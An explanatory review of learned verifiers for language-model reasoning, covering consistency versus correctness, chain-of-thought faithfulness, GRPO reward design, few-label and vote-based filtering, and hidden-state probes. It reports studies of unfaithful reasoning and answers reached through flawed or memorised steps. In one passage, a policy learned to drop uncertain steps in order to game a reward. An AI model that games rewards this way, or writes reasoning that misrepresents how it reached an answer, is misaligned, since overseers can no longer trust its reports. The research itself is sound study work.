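# Learned verifiers that check a model's answer against its reasoning, and how well they track correctness

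## What does it mean to check an answer against its reasoning?

A large language model can answer a question directly or write out intermediate steps first. These steps are called its chain of thought, or reasoning chain. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao et al., 2025) describes the pattern as question, reasoning steps, answer. Writing the steps tends to improve the answer and leaves a record that a second program can process. A verifier is a program or trained model that scores a proposed answer, with or without the reasoning as input. The simplest verifiers are a few lines of code that compare the answer with a known one, called the reference answer. Learned verifiers, which much of the literature calls reward models, are neural networks trained on examples to score answers.

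A score can mean quite different things, though, and papers do not always distinguish between them. A small shopping problem shows the differences.

### Four answers to one problem

Pens cost 2 pounds for 3. How much do 12 pens cost? Twelve pens make 4 groups of 3, each group costs 2 pounds, and the total is 8 pounds. Suppose a model produces these four responses:

| Response | Written reasoning | Final answer | Answer follows from the reasoning? | Answer right? |
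|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 4 groups at 2 pounds, total 8 | 8 | yes | yes |
| (b) | 4 groups at 2 pounds, total 8 | 9 | no | no |
| (c) | misreads the price as 2 pounds per pen, total 24 | 24 | yes | no |
| (d) | misreads the price as 2 pounds per pen, total 24 | 8 | no | yes |

A final answer is consistent if it follows from the written reasoning, whether or not either is right, and correct if it is true. A consistency judge accepts (a) and (c), while a correctness judge accepts (a) and (d). In practice, researchers nearly always judge correctness by comparing the final answer with a reference answer, which can itself be wrong. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or unphysical.

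Responses like (c) and (d) do occur in practice. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (Zhao, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer questions about images, using another language model, Qwen3-32B, to judge consistency. The researchers told the judge to ignore whether the answer was right. In one response, the model reasoned that a bus was closer to a traffic cone than a trailer was, and chose the bus. The answer was wrong, but the judge passed it, as it would pass the 24-pound answer in (c). In another, the model reasoned that a room had one curtain but chose the option for two, which was right. The judge failed it, as it would fail (d). Three different judge models gave the same verdict on 92.3% of responses to one benchmark and 94.2% on another, so this kind of consistency seems fairly easy to judge from the text.

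This check is also minimal. The judge compared the answer only with the last conclusion in the chain, which allowed the model to revise its conclusion along the way, and it was instructed to pass responses that contained no reasoning. A stricter judge would check whether each step supports the next.

Terminology varies between papers. Zhao and colleagues call their measure "faithfulness", by which they mean agreement between reasoning and answer. *FACT-E* (2026) defines "CoT-to-answer consistency" as the probability that a chain of thought leads to the correct answer, which is closer to correctness.

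### Faithfulness, and what the text cannot show

Faithfulness, in the stronger sense mostly used in the rest of the literature, means that the written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer. A response's place in the table doesn't settle whether it is faithful. The model behind (a) may have met the same exercise in training, recalled the 8, and then written a derivation for it. That response would be consistent and correct but unfaithful. The model behind (c) may really have multiplied 12 by 2, in which case its chain is wrong but faithful. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting unfaithful chains, instructs judges that flawed steps can still be faithful if the model really reasoned that way. The text itself gives reason for suspicion only in (b) and (d), because an 8 at the end of a chain that reached 24 probably came from somewhere else.

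Researchers usually test faithfulness by removing or altering the model's reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists the common interventions: asking for the answer before any reasoning, inserting a mistake into the steps, rewording them, or replacing them with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same when the steps are removed or corrupted, the model probably did not need them.

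*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) maps which earlier steps in a chain of reasoning logically support each later step, then estimates how strongly the model's prediction of a step depends on everything before it. Any dependence beyond the supporting steps counts as unfaithful, because the chain does not show it. Across mathematical and multi-hop questions (those that require combining several facts), unfaithfulness at the answer was associated with greater uncertainty in the model's predictions. Its association with correctness was weak or inconsistent, which suggests that a faithfulness score would be a poor substitute for a correctness score.

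One model could calculate an answer and another could remember it, yet both could write (a) word for word, and no reader could tell them apart from the text. This is one reason to look inside the model. As the model processes each token (a word or part of a word), every layer computes a vector of activations, called the hidden state. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as correctness, from hidden states. *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs* (2026) gives a simple example of the general approach. The method attaches two statements to each question and sampled answer, one calling the answer true and one calling it false, and a verifier scores the model's internal representations of both versions. The method then uses those scores to pick one answer from several samples. Using internal representations does not make such a verifier a test of faithfulness,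 however. A probe trained on right and wrong answers learns to predict correctness, or whatever accompanied correctness in its training data.

### Why score consistency at all?

The first reason to use a judge that accepts 24 pounds for the pens is that reference answers are scarce. Code that checks answers against a key works only where a key exists, and *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives this limit as a main reason for training verifiers instead. *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (Kato, Chu and colleagues, 2026) points to education, law and medicine, where textbooks and websites supply many questions but an expert has to confirm each answer. A consistency judge needs only the question and the response.

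The other reason is that checking only the answer does not test the reasoning. Kato and colleagues object to the common assumption that if the final answer is right, the steps leading to it are right too. Yeadon and colleagues measured how often that assumption fails for strong models. They collected 237 solutions to 79 physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and labelled each for its final answer and for the first false step. They found 130 solutions with a right answer and no errors, 83 with a wrong answer, and 24 with a right answer but an error in the reasoning. So about 16% of the right answers (24 of 154) came with flawed reasoning. This figure is uncertain because physicists and language models, labelling independently, agreed on whether a solution contained an error only 79.3% of the time, and the lead author had to settle 16 of the 24 cases.

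Other estimates are much higher. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined 10,734 reasoning chains from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of right answers, depending on the model. These figures also depend on the paper's choice of 0.8 as the cutoff on its own reasoning score.

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined correct answers with unsound reasoning and sorted them by hand. One type is numerical coincidence, such as cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4. Another is an error that doesn't affect the final answer, as when a model finds −5 instead of 5 but the question asks for the absolute value. A "miracle step" is an abrupt jump to the correct answer after a derivation that doesn't lead to it. The team also asked the model to answer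 without reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct one for 83% of the miracle-step problems, against 63% for the other types, which fits the idea that the model had memorised the answer. Larger models also reach correct answers through unsound reasoning. On 32 questions chosen because a small model's correct answers to them all had unsound reasoning, so did 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25.

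A consistency judge would catch some of these errors. It would fail a chain that ends in 24 followed by an answer of 8, and it should fail a miracle step if it reads the whole derivation. It would pass the cancelled 6s, because the answer 1/4 does follow from what the model wrote. Similarly, in the pen problem, a chain that subtracts the 4 groups from the 12 pens also reaches 8, so its answer is both consistent and correct even though the argument is nonsense. Neither an answer key nor a simple consistency check measures whether the steps are sound.

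### What the score is for

The survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues groups the uses of a verifier's score by stage. When a model is answering questions, the system can use the score to choose among samples. In best-of-N selection, the model produces N answers and the system keeps the one the verifier scores highest. Before training, a developer can use the score to filter data by having the model answer many questions and keeping only the responses the verifier approves for training. The verifier's approval serves as a pseudo-label, a model-produced label that training treats as true. During reinforcement learning, the score can be the reward. The model being trained is called the policy, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely.

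The standard measures of a verifier all count its two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a right answer that it rejects. The Youden index, J, is the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted. A J of 1 is perfect, and a J of 0 means the verifier's decisions carry no information about correctness. Over the four pen responses, a consistency judge used to predict correctness has a J of exactly 0. AUROC is the chance that a verifier scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, and guessing gives 0.5.

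Much of the research on rewards uses one algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Earlier practice relied on a second network, about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect on a given question. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of responses to the same question and compares each reward with the rest of the group:

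$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$ and $\hat{A}_i$ is its advantage, which sets how much the update raises or lowers the probability of that response.

If the four pen responses form the group and a correctness judge sets the rewards, responses (a), (b), (c) and (d) get 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The update makes (a) and (d) more likely and the other two less likely. Every token in a response receives the same advantage, so the misreading in (d) is reinforced as much as the correct answer after it. If a consistency judge sets the rewards instead, they become 1, 0, 1 and 0, and the advantages become +1, −1, +1 and −1. The update now favours the confidently stated 24 in (c) and discourages the unexplained 8 in (d). Experiments are needed to show whether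 a policy trained this way gives better answers.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that the division in GRPO gives extra weight to questions where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. If the verifier accepts only one response of the four, that response gets +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. In a group of 64, the size *DeepSeekMath* used, a single accepted response would get about +7.9. If that response is a false positive, the largest adjustment in the group reinforces a mistake. When all the rewards are equal, the group provides no training signal, and implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

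### Where trained verifiers came from

The approach goes back to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). The OpenAI team wrote GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems, and fine-tuned a language model to solve them. They then sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and gave each solution an outcome label, which marked it right or wrong by its final answer alone. They used these labels to train the verifier, a second language model with a small added output that predicted the probability that a solution was correct. At test time, the system sampled 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier scored highest. With this method, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model.

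Several later difficulties already appear in that paper. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged that some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning and are therefore labelled correct in the training data. They found that a verifier much smaller than the generator still worked well, and suspected that it often relied more on coarse heuristics than on thorough checking. Performance improved with up to about 400 samples per problem and then began to fall, which they attributed to the search finding solutions that the verifier wrongly scored highly. Training on outcome labels did not prevent the verifier from responding to reasoning, since in one example it gave a low score to a solution that reached the right answer with a faulty explanation.

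Two papers from 2024 changed how verifiers are trained and how they score solutions. Self-improvement methods at the time trained a model on its own correct solutions and discarded the incorrect ones. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) used both. The correct solutions trained the next generator, and pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem trained a verifier to prefer the correct one. After three rounds, test accuracy on mathematics and coding was 4 to 17 percentage points above earlier self-improvement and verification methods. In *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024), the verifier reads a problem and a solution and is asked whether the answer is correct. Its score is the probability that it replies "Yes". It can also write out its own check before answering, and average the score over several such checks. Using such a verifier to select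 among solutions from Gemini 1.0 Pro raised the share of GSM8K problems solved from 73% to 93.4%.

All three verifiers learned from correctness labels, and none was trained specifically to judge consistency. One could still accept a wrong answer that is consistent with its reasoning. Zhang and colleagues show a solution to a problem in which two streaming services cost 10 dollars a month each, with 20% off for taking both. The solution overlooks the word "each", calculates a price of 8 dollars for the pair instead of 16, and carries the error consistently through to its final answer. A conventional verifier, trained as a classifier, scored the solution 0.999, while the verifier that wrote out its own check scored it 0.0015.

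## How is a verifier trained from a few labelled answers, and what do the labels teach it?

The GSM8K verifier was trained on thousands of questions with known answers. Kato and colleagues tried to train a useful one with 200. They assume that judging a solution is easier to learn than producing one, so a small set of labels should be more useful for training a verifier than for training a model to produce solutions. The verifier can then pick training data from a large pool of questions that have no reference answers.

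### Six steps from 200 labels

The method uses one base model in two roles, as a generator that writes solutions and as a verifier that reads them.

1. The generator writes reasoning and an answer for each labelled question.
2. A script compares each answer with the reference answer and labels the whole response "true" if they match and "false" if they don't.
3. A second copy of the model learns to output "true" or "false" after reading the question, the reasoning and the answer. This copy is the verifier.
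4. The generator writes reasoning and an answer for each question in the unlabelled pool.
5. The verifier reads these new responses, and the method keeps those that it calls true with high confidence.
6. The generator trains on the labelled questions plus the surviving responses, by ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which makes it more likely to reproduce the text it trains on.

Step 5 needs a measure of confidence. After reading response $j$, the verifier assigns a probability $p_j(v)$ to every token $v$ in its vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$. Kato and colleagues use the entropy of that distribution:

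$$h(p_j) = -\sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}} p_j(v) \log p_j(v)$$

Entropy is zero when all the probability sits on one token, and it grows as the probability spreads out. The selection rule is

$$\mathcal{D}_{\text{pseudo}} = \{(x_j, r_j, \hat{y}_j) \mid z_j = \text{true},\ h(p_j) < \tau\}$$

where $x_j$ is the question, $r_j$ the reasoning, $\hat{y}_j$ the answer, $z_j$ the verdict and $\tau$ a threshold. Suppose the verifier gives one pen solution 0.98 for "true" and 0.02 for "false". The entropy is about 0.10. If it gives another solution 0.6 and 0.4, the verdict is still "true" but the entropy is about 0.67, and a strict threshold drops the response. Kato and colleagues set the threshold to keep roughly the most confident tenth.

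The experiments covered two tasks. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model with half a billion parameters, worked on maths problems from Orca-Math, and Llama3-8B worked on questions about images from GQA. For GQA, the language model writes a short program instead of prose reasoning. If the question is whether a picture contains both ties and glasses, the program locates and counts each and returns "yes" if both counts are above zero. Separate vision models then run the program.

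| Training data | Orca-Math accuracy (%) | GQA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2 | 52.2 |
| 200 labelled questions | 26.6 | 51.8 |
| 200 labelled, plus every response to the unlabelled pool | 25.6 | 52.0 |
| 200 labelled, plus every response the verifier called true | 27.4 | 53.6 |
| 200 labelled, plus the most confident "true" responses | 30.1 | 54.1 |
| 3,000 labelled (Orca-Math) or 2,000 labelled (GQA) | 30.6 | 54.5 |

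The pool held 100,000 questions for Orca-Math and about 91,000 for GQA. The strict filter kept 2,911 responses for Orca-Math and 3,551 for GQA. On both tasks, the resulting verifier did nearly as well as one trained on 10 to 15 times as many labels.

These are small differences on small tests. Orca-Math had 500 test questions, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, and the gain from 26.6% to 30.1% is only 17 or 18 questions. GQA had 1,912 test questions and smaller gains. The 200 labels also exclude the labelled validation questions, 500 for Orca-Math and 891 for GQA, which Kato and colleagues used to decide when to stop training and how strictly to filter. If the run with 3,000 labels used the same validation set, the Orca-Math totals are 700 and 3,500 labels, so the method needed a fifth as many labels rather than a fifteenth.

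### What the confidence filter adds

The generator learned almost nothing from its own unfiltered output, so the gain must come from the selection. On Orca-Math, strict filtering mattered more than the amount of data. With a pool of only 10,000 questions, training on the 285 responses with the highest confidence brought accuracy to 28.2%, slightly higher than training on all 34,731 responses labelled true from the full pool. On GQA, the confidence filter added only half a point with the full pool, and it lowered accuracy with a pool of about 9,000. There, the 338 responses that passed the filter gave 52.2%, compared with 53.4% for all 3,923 that the verifier had labelled true.

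Kato and colleagues also compared entropy with a simpler measure, the probability of the verdict token. They ranked responses by each measure and discarded more and more of the least confident ones. The share of correct answers among the remaining responses hardly changed when they used probability, but with entropy it rose sharply once only the top tenth remained. They attribute this to poorly calibrated probabilities, meaning that the verifier's confidence is higher than its accuracy.

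That explanation seems incomplete, because poor calibration changes the probabilities but needn't change their order. If the verifier split all its probability between "true" and "false", a higher probability of "true" would always mean lower entropy among the accepted responses, so both measures would rank them identically. The extra information in the entropy presumably comes from how the verifier spreads its remaining probability over other tokens. It isn't obvious why that should track correctness, or whether it would for another model.

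Even fewer labels may be enough if the model already judges answers well. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used about a hundred labels to correct the probabilities that an existing language model gave when asked whether a final answer was correct. A policy trained with the corrected probabilities as its reward scored within 0.1 points of a policy trained on the answer key, which scored 76.9%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −1.8 to 1.5 points.

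### What the labels record

Step 2 assumes that a right answer implies right reasoning, an assumption Kato and colleagues criticise in earlier methods. The labelling script does not check the reasoning, so it marks pen response (d) true along with (a). The paper calls its verifier a reasoning-correctness classifier, but its training target is whether the answer will match. The verifier may still learn to recognise bad reasoning, because bad reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer. How well it learns this depends on how often bad reasoning leads to a right one.

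He, Liu and Sanchez (2026), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision*, write the quality of a selected response as a product:

$$\Pr(\text{answer right, reasoning valid}) = \Pr(\text{answer right}) \times \Pr(\text{reasoning valid} \mid \text{answer right})$$

Filtering on confidence in the answer mainly raises the first factor on the right-hand side. The second depends on the task and the generator.

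Wu, Zhang and Zhao (2024), in *Mitigating Misleading Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Selective Filtering*, built an early filter called SelF-Reasoner from small T5 language models. One model writes a reasoning chain, and a filter classifies the chain as valid or invalid. If the chain passes, an answering model takes the answer from it; otherwise, the answering model answers the question directly. The filter learned from labels that marked a chain valid if it led to the right answer.

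On ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the largest version scored 87.2%, compared with 85.0% when the system always used the chain and 86.5% when it always answered directly. The smallest version scored 69.6%, below the 71.5% it reached by always answering directly. With the largest models, the filter accepted 80% of the chains that led to right answers and 22% of those that led to wrong ones, which gives a J of 0.58.

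Wu and colleagues also had people read a sample of the chains. The readers judged 94% to 96% of the chains that led to right answers to be correct, and 2% of those that led to wrong answers, so in this case answer matching gave nearly the same labels as a human reader would have. The models had learned from explanations supplied with the dataset, which often followed a template closely, and this may have left few ways to reach a right answer through faulty reasoning.

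### How often flawed reasoning reaches the right answer

Kawabata and Sugawara (2024), in *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation*, found almost the opposite. They gave Llama-2 7B yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, which require several facts and some inference. The model answered 59% correctly. GPT-4, given the dataset's supporting facts, judged the reasoning valid in only 19% of the solutions with correct answers. Its verdicts agreed fairly well with the researchers' on 100 samples (a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

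Chance helps explain the low figure. About 11% of all the solutions had both a right answer and valid reasoning. If valid reasoning always leads to the right answer, the other 89% must have been right about 54% of the time, barely better than chance. On a yes-or-no task with a weak generator, most of the solutions a verifier learns to call "true" reached the right answer by luck.

The number of possible answers should therefore matter a lot, and *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) supports this. It used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare models' solutions with reference solutions on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and found that right answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare for every model tested. But when models had to choose the better of two responses and explain the choice, a task with only two possible verdicts, they often chose correctly and gave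 a flawed explanation. GQA has many questions with short answers, like the one about ties and glasses. A program that didn't check for glasses would still be right whenever the picture had no ties, so Kato and colleagues' labels are probably less trustworthy on GQA than on Orca-Math.

A right answer can still follow flawed reasoning when there are many possible answers. Mang and colleagues found their miracle steps on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers run from 0 to 999, and on olympiad problems whose answers include equations and intervals. A model could rarely have guessed these answers by chance, but it could have memorised them. In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, an average of 55% of right answers had flawed reasoning on GSM8K, where the answer can be any number, and 51% on ARC, where the model picks from a few options. HotpotQA, which tests knowledge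 across several documents, had the highest rate at 68%.

Difficulty also matters. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check mathematical solutions step by step. The annotators overlooked slips that didn't affect the result and counted four kinds of fault:

- skipping essential steps
- faulty logic, such as an unjustified assumption
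- miscalculation
- misreading a concept or the problem

Flawed solutions became more common as the problems got harder. On AIME, models specialised in mathematics produced fewer of them than general models did. Even a specialised model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower rate than the general-purpose Llama-3.1-70B, which tended to jump to its answers.

Wang and colleagues sampled up to 256 solutions per problem and used a 72-billion-parameter reward model to choose among them. Accuracy rose, but the gap between the automatic and human scores persisted. The flaws were even more common when the team counted a problem as solved if any of its samples had the right answer. This is a concern for self-training, because many such methods collect data on hard problems by sampling until a solution matches the answer key.

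Automatic judges give widely varying rates of flawed reasoning behind right answers. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Qwen3-32B to examine three models' solutions to a set of mathematics problems, and it flagged 20% to 40% of the solutions with right answers. Some of those flags may be wrong, since Ding and colleagues also found that several models over-criticise, for instance by treating an unsimplified fraction as an error. Wang and colleagues found that even GPT-4o was poor at spotting the flaws their annotators had identified. The near-zero rate on MATH-500 came from a judge that had a reference solution to compare against, on problems that current models find fairly easy. Flawed reasoning behind right answers is probably rare on easy mathematics and common near the limit of what a model can do, which is also where extra training data would be most useful.

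### Shortcuts on science benchmarks

The same pattern appears in stronger models. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for solutions that replace the step a problem is meant to test with guessing, enumeration or numerical search. These shortcuts made up 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% at competition level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. Among correct answers to the competition and Humanity's Last Exam problems, the share that used shortcuts ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, with GPT-5.5 at 21%.

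To measure how much the shortcuts added to accuracy, Ren and colleagues instructed three of the models not to use them and allowed them to abstain. Under the strictest instruction, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3% and abstentions rose from zero to 22.5%. The share of answers that were both right and properly derived fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. Most of the lost accuracy had therefore come from shortcuts that the models could not replace with a derivation.

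These figures need some care, for two reasons. One concerns the detector, a vote among three language models. Against labels from PhD-level experts, it missed 39% of shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of clean solutions. Ren and colleagues conclude that their rates are lower bounds. With those error rates, however, false alarms would outnumber misses wherever fewer than about 30% of solutions are shortcuts, so the conclusion is safe only for the models and benchmarks with the most shortcuts. (The false-alarm rate must be far lower on textbook problems, since the detector flagged only 2.2% of solutions there.)

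A shortcut can be sound reasoning. In one example, the task is to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, tested nearby numbers and found six primes with the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it avoids the intended number theory. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so the matching product proves the answer is correct. A verifier that checks whether the answer follows from the reasoning should accept it.

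*Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) avoids the need for a judge. The method cuts off a model's response after 90% of its reasoning and has the model finish it again. If the reasoning in a correct response had nearly determined the answer, almost every new ending should also be right. For short, correct responses to hard problems, only about 74% of the new endings were right. This doesn't prove that the other 26% started from bad reasoning, since the last tenth may contain steps needed to reach the answer. The same test on incorrect responses showed that the reasoning in many of them had been leading to the right answer. Answer labels therefore mark some poor reasoning as true and some good reasoning as false.

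### Giving the verifier better examples

Kawabata and Sugawara tested how flawed examples affect a verifier. They trained three verifiers on StrategyQA, using solutions with wrong answers as the negative examples and varying only the positive ones. For the first verifier, the positive examples were solutions with right answers, whatever their reasoning. For the second, they were solutions with right answers whose reasoning GPT-4 had also approved. For the third, they were solutions with wrong answers that had been replaced with the right ones, which gives something like pen response (d).

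At test time, each verifier chose among five solutions: one fully valid, two with a right answer but invalid reasoning, and two with a wrong answer. Picking at random would find the valid one 20% of the time. The verifier trained on swapped answers found it about that often, and the one trained on GPT-4's selection did best. As the researchers replaced the ordinary positive examples with approved ones, a tenth at a time, the verifier became steadily better at finding the valid solution but picked a right answer about as often as before.

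Using GPT-4 to approve solutions is expensive, so REPS uses only the generator, in a kind of knockout tournament. The generator writes many solutions to a question, and REPS keeps eight that have the right answer. It pairs them off and prompts the generator to pick the more factual and logical explanation in each pair. The generator picks five times per pair, and the majority decides. The order of the two explanations alternates to counter the model's preference for one position. REPS then pairs the winners until one solution remains, after seven matches and 35 comparisons. That solution becomes the positive training example for the question.

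| Dataset | Picked the valid solution: answer labels only (%) | Picked the valid solution: REPS (%) | Accuracy of chosen answers: answer labels only (%) | Accuracy of chosen answers: REPS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 38.9 | 53.1 | 52.4 | 54.8 |
| DROP | 36.0 | 40.9 | 45.8 | 46.9 |
| StrategyQA | 30.1 | 39.0 | 67.1 | 67.3 |

REPS clearly helps a verifier find sound reasoning but hardly helps it find right answers. The gain was smallest on DROP, a reading task with arithmetic, where the researchers think a right answer is already a decent sign of sound reasoning. Asking the model to score each explanation separately, instead of comparing pairs, worked about as well on DROP but much worse on ARC-Challenge and StrategyQA.

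In larger tournaments, with more candidates and more comparisons per match, the winning explanations grew longer and the resulting verifier picked the valid solution less often. The model is mildly biased toward long explanations, and each extra round of selection strengthens that bias. REPS also doesn't reduce the need for labels, because it uses the reference answer to every training question to choose its eight candidates.

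Results from training suggest that better reasoning labels matter beyond helping people who read the explanations, even if they barely improve the choice of answers. Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning, rewarding only right answers. Its accuracy rose steadily during training, but the share of right answers with flawed reasoning stayed near 30%. They then built a 4-billion-parameter verifier to find the first error in a solution and changed the reward to 1 for a right answer with sound reasoning, 0 for a right answer with flawed reasoning, and −1 for a wrong answer.

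Under GRPO, the effect of that middle reward changes as the policy improves. In a group of eight responses with one sound, one flawed and six wrong, the mean reward is −0.625, so the flawed response scores above average and becomes more likely. Later, with five sound, one flawed and two wrong, the mean is 0.375 and the same response becomes less likely. Training therefore encourages correct answers reached by flawed reasoning while most responses are wrong, then discourages them once sound responses are common. The new reward gave higher accuracy than the answer-only reward on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and graduate-level science questions, and lowered the share of flawed solutions. A different reward, for the proportion of steps before the first error, worked less well because the policy learned to leave out any step it was unsure of.

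### Filtering by repeated votes

A developer with no labels at all can ask the generator to check its own work several times and count the votes. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, studied this with Gemma 3 models. The verifier is the same model with a different instruction. If $Z_k$ is 1 when the $k$-th of $n$ checks calls a response correct and 0 otherwise, the correctness rate is

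$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} Z_k$$

The method labels the response positive if $\hat{p} \ge \tau$, labels it negative if $1 - \hat{p} \ge \tau$, and otherwise discards it. Training then makes positive responses more likely relative to negative responses to the same question.

The task was to identify the liars in logic puzzles where each person either always lies or always tells the truth. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, so Qi and colleagues could also measure how well true labels would have worked.

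| Labels used in one round of training | 1B model, accuracy (%) | 4B model, accuracy (%) | 12B model, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.8 | 31.0 | 47.5 |
| Votes, threshold 0.5 | 5.7 | 38.4 | 48.0 |
| Votes, threshold 0.6 | 5.6 | 40.7 | 51.1 |
| Votes, threshold 0.8 | 8.4 | 39.7 | 47.5 |
| True labels | 12.5 | 46.6 | 53.6 |

A higher threshold made the verifier's labels more accurate but did not reliably improve the trained model, because very strict voting leaves little data. Kato and colleagues' entropy filter had the same problem with its small GQA pool. The 1-billion-parameter model got worse at most thresholds, so its votes seem to have carried too little information to learn from. Kato and colleagues' generator was half that size and still improved, perhaps because 200 labels had linked its verifier's confidence to actual answers, though the tasks differ too much to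 be sure.

The entropy filter recovered about 90% of the gain from true labels on Orca-Math, while voting recovered about 60% for the 4B model on the puzzles. This comparison favours the filter, because Kato and colleagues measured it against training on only 3,000 labels. True labels for their whole pool of 100,000 questions would have set a harder target. The filter does have a practical advantage, since it needs one reading of each response and voting needs several.

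He and colleagues vote on the answers instead of the verdicts. They sample several solutions to a question and keep the question if most of the answers agree. In their pilot on four arithmetic datasets, 91% to 100% of the accepted answers were correct, but the model already scored 88% to 100% without any filter, so there were few wrong answers to remove. Using the accepted solutions as worked examples in the prompt changed accuracy by at most two questions in either direction. The method also keeps the shortest of the solutions that agree, which could be a poor choice on harder problems if short correct responses are the ones with unreliable reasoning.

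Voting of either kind removes errors that vary from one attempt to the next. But when a model makes the same mistake every time, as it may when a wrong answer has coherent reasoning, unanimous votes add the mistake to the training data. Repeating the procedure doesn't remove it. After a first round of training on its own votes, Qi and colleagues' 4B model reached at best 43.3% with a second round of votes, compared with 53.2% when the second round used true labels.

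## How can a verifier read correctness from hidden states?

A probe costs much less than repeated voting or a text-based verifier, because the generator has already computed the hidden states by the time it finishes writing. To build one, a developer saves the hidden states while the model solves a set of questions, gives each solution an outcome label, and trains a small classifier to predict the labels. The simplest classifier is logistic regression:

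$$p(\text{right} \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

Here $h$ is a hidden state, $w$ holds one learned weight for each of its components, $b$ is a learned constant, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the result into a probability. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers that each produce 4,096 numbers per token, or about 131,000 in total. Probes differ mainly in which of these numbers they use and how they combine them. Hidden states also differ between models, so each model normally needs its own probe, and building one requires access to the model's activations.

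### Scoring intermediate answers

Reasoning models, trained to write very long chains of thought, often reach an answer, express doubt and try again. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, built a probe to score each of these intermediate answers. They split the chain wherever words such as "wait" or "alternatively" signalled a new attempt. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, extracted the answer from each piece and compared it with the reference answer. The probe's input was the last layer's hidden state at the piece's final token. The probe could be a small neural network, but a linear one often did about as well.

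With an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, the probe's AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH and 0.67 on a set of logic puzzles. Probes trained on one of the two mathematics sets worked well on the other, but the GSM8K probe scored only 0.56 on the logic puzzles.

Zhang and colleagues tested the probe as a rule for when to stop reasoning, but did not compare it with a text-based verifier. On MATH, stopping at the first answer that scored at least 0.85 saved about 24% of the tokens, and accuracy went from 88.6% to 88.2%. Always stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe with the same number of tokens.

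The probe could also predict correctness before the model had written the answer. A tenth of the way through a piece, its accuracy was 14 points below its peak of 79%. These accuracies are hard to interpret because about 77% of this model's intermediate answers on MATH were right, so always predicting "right" would have been nearly as accurate as the probe at its best. The training also gave extra weight to the rarer wrong answers, which tends to lower accuracy. AUROC is a better guide because a constant prediction scores only 0.5.

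### LiLaVe: many hidden states, one average

*Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies* (Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues, 2025) describes LiLaVe, a verifier that uses 80 hidden states per solution, from five layers at each of the last 16 tokens. LiLaVe scores each state separately and averages the scores. Its classifier is a set of gradient-boosted decision trees, in which each small tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Training the classifier takes about three minutes on ordinary processors. For each dataset, the team used 1,000 labelled questions, which the model answered at five levels of randomness.

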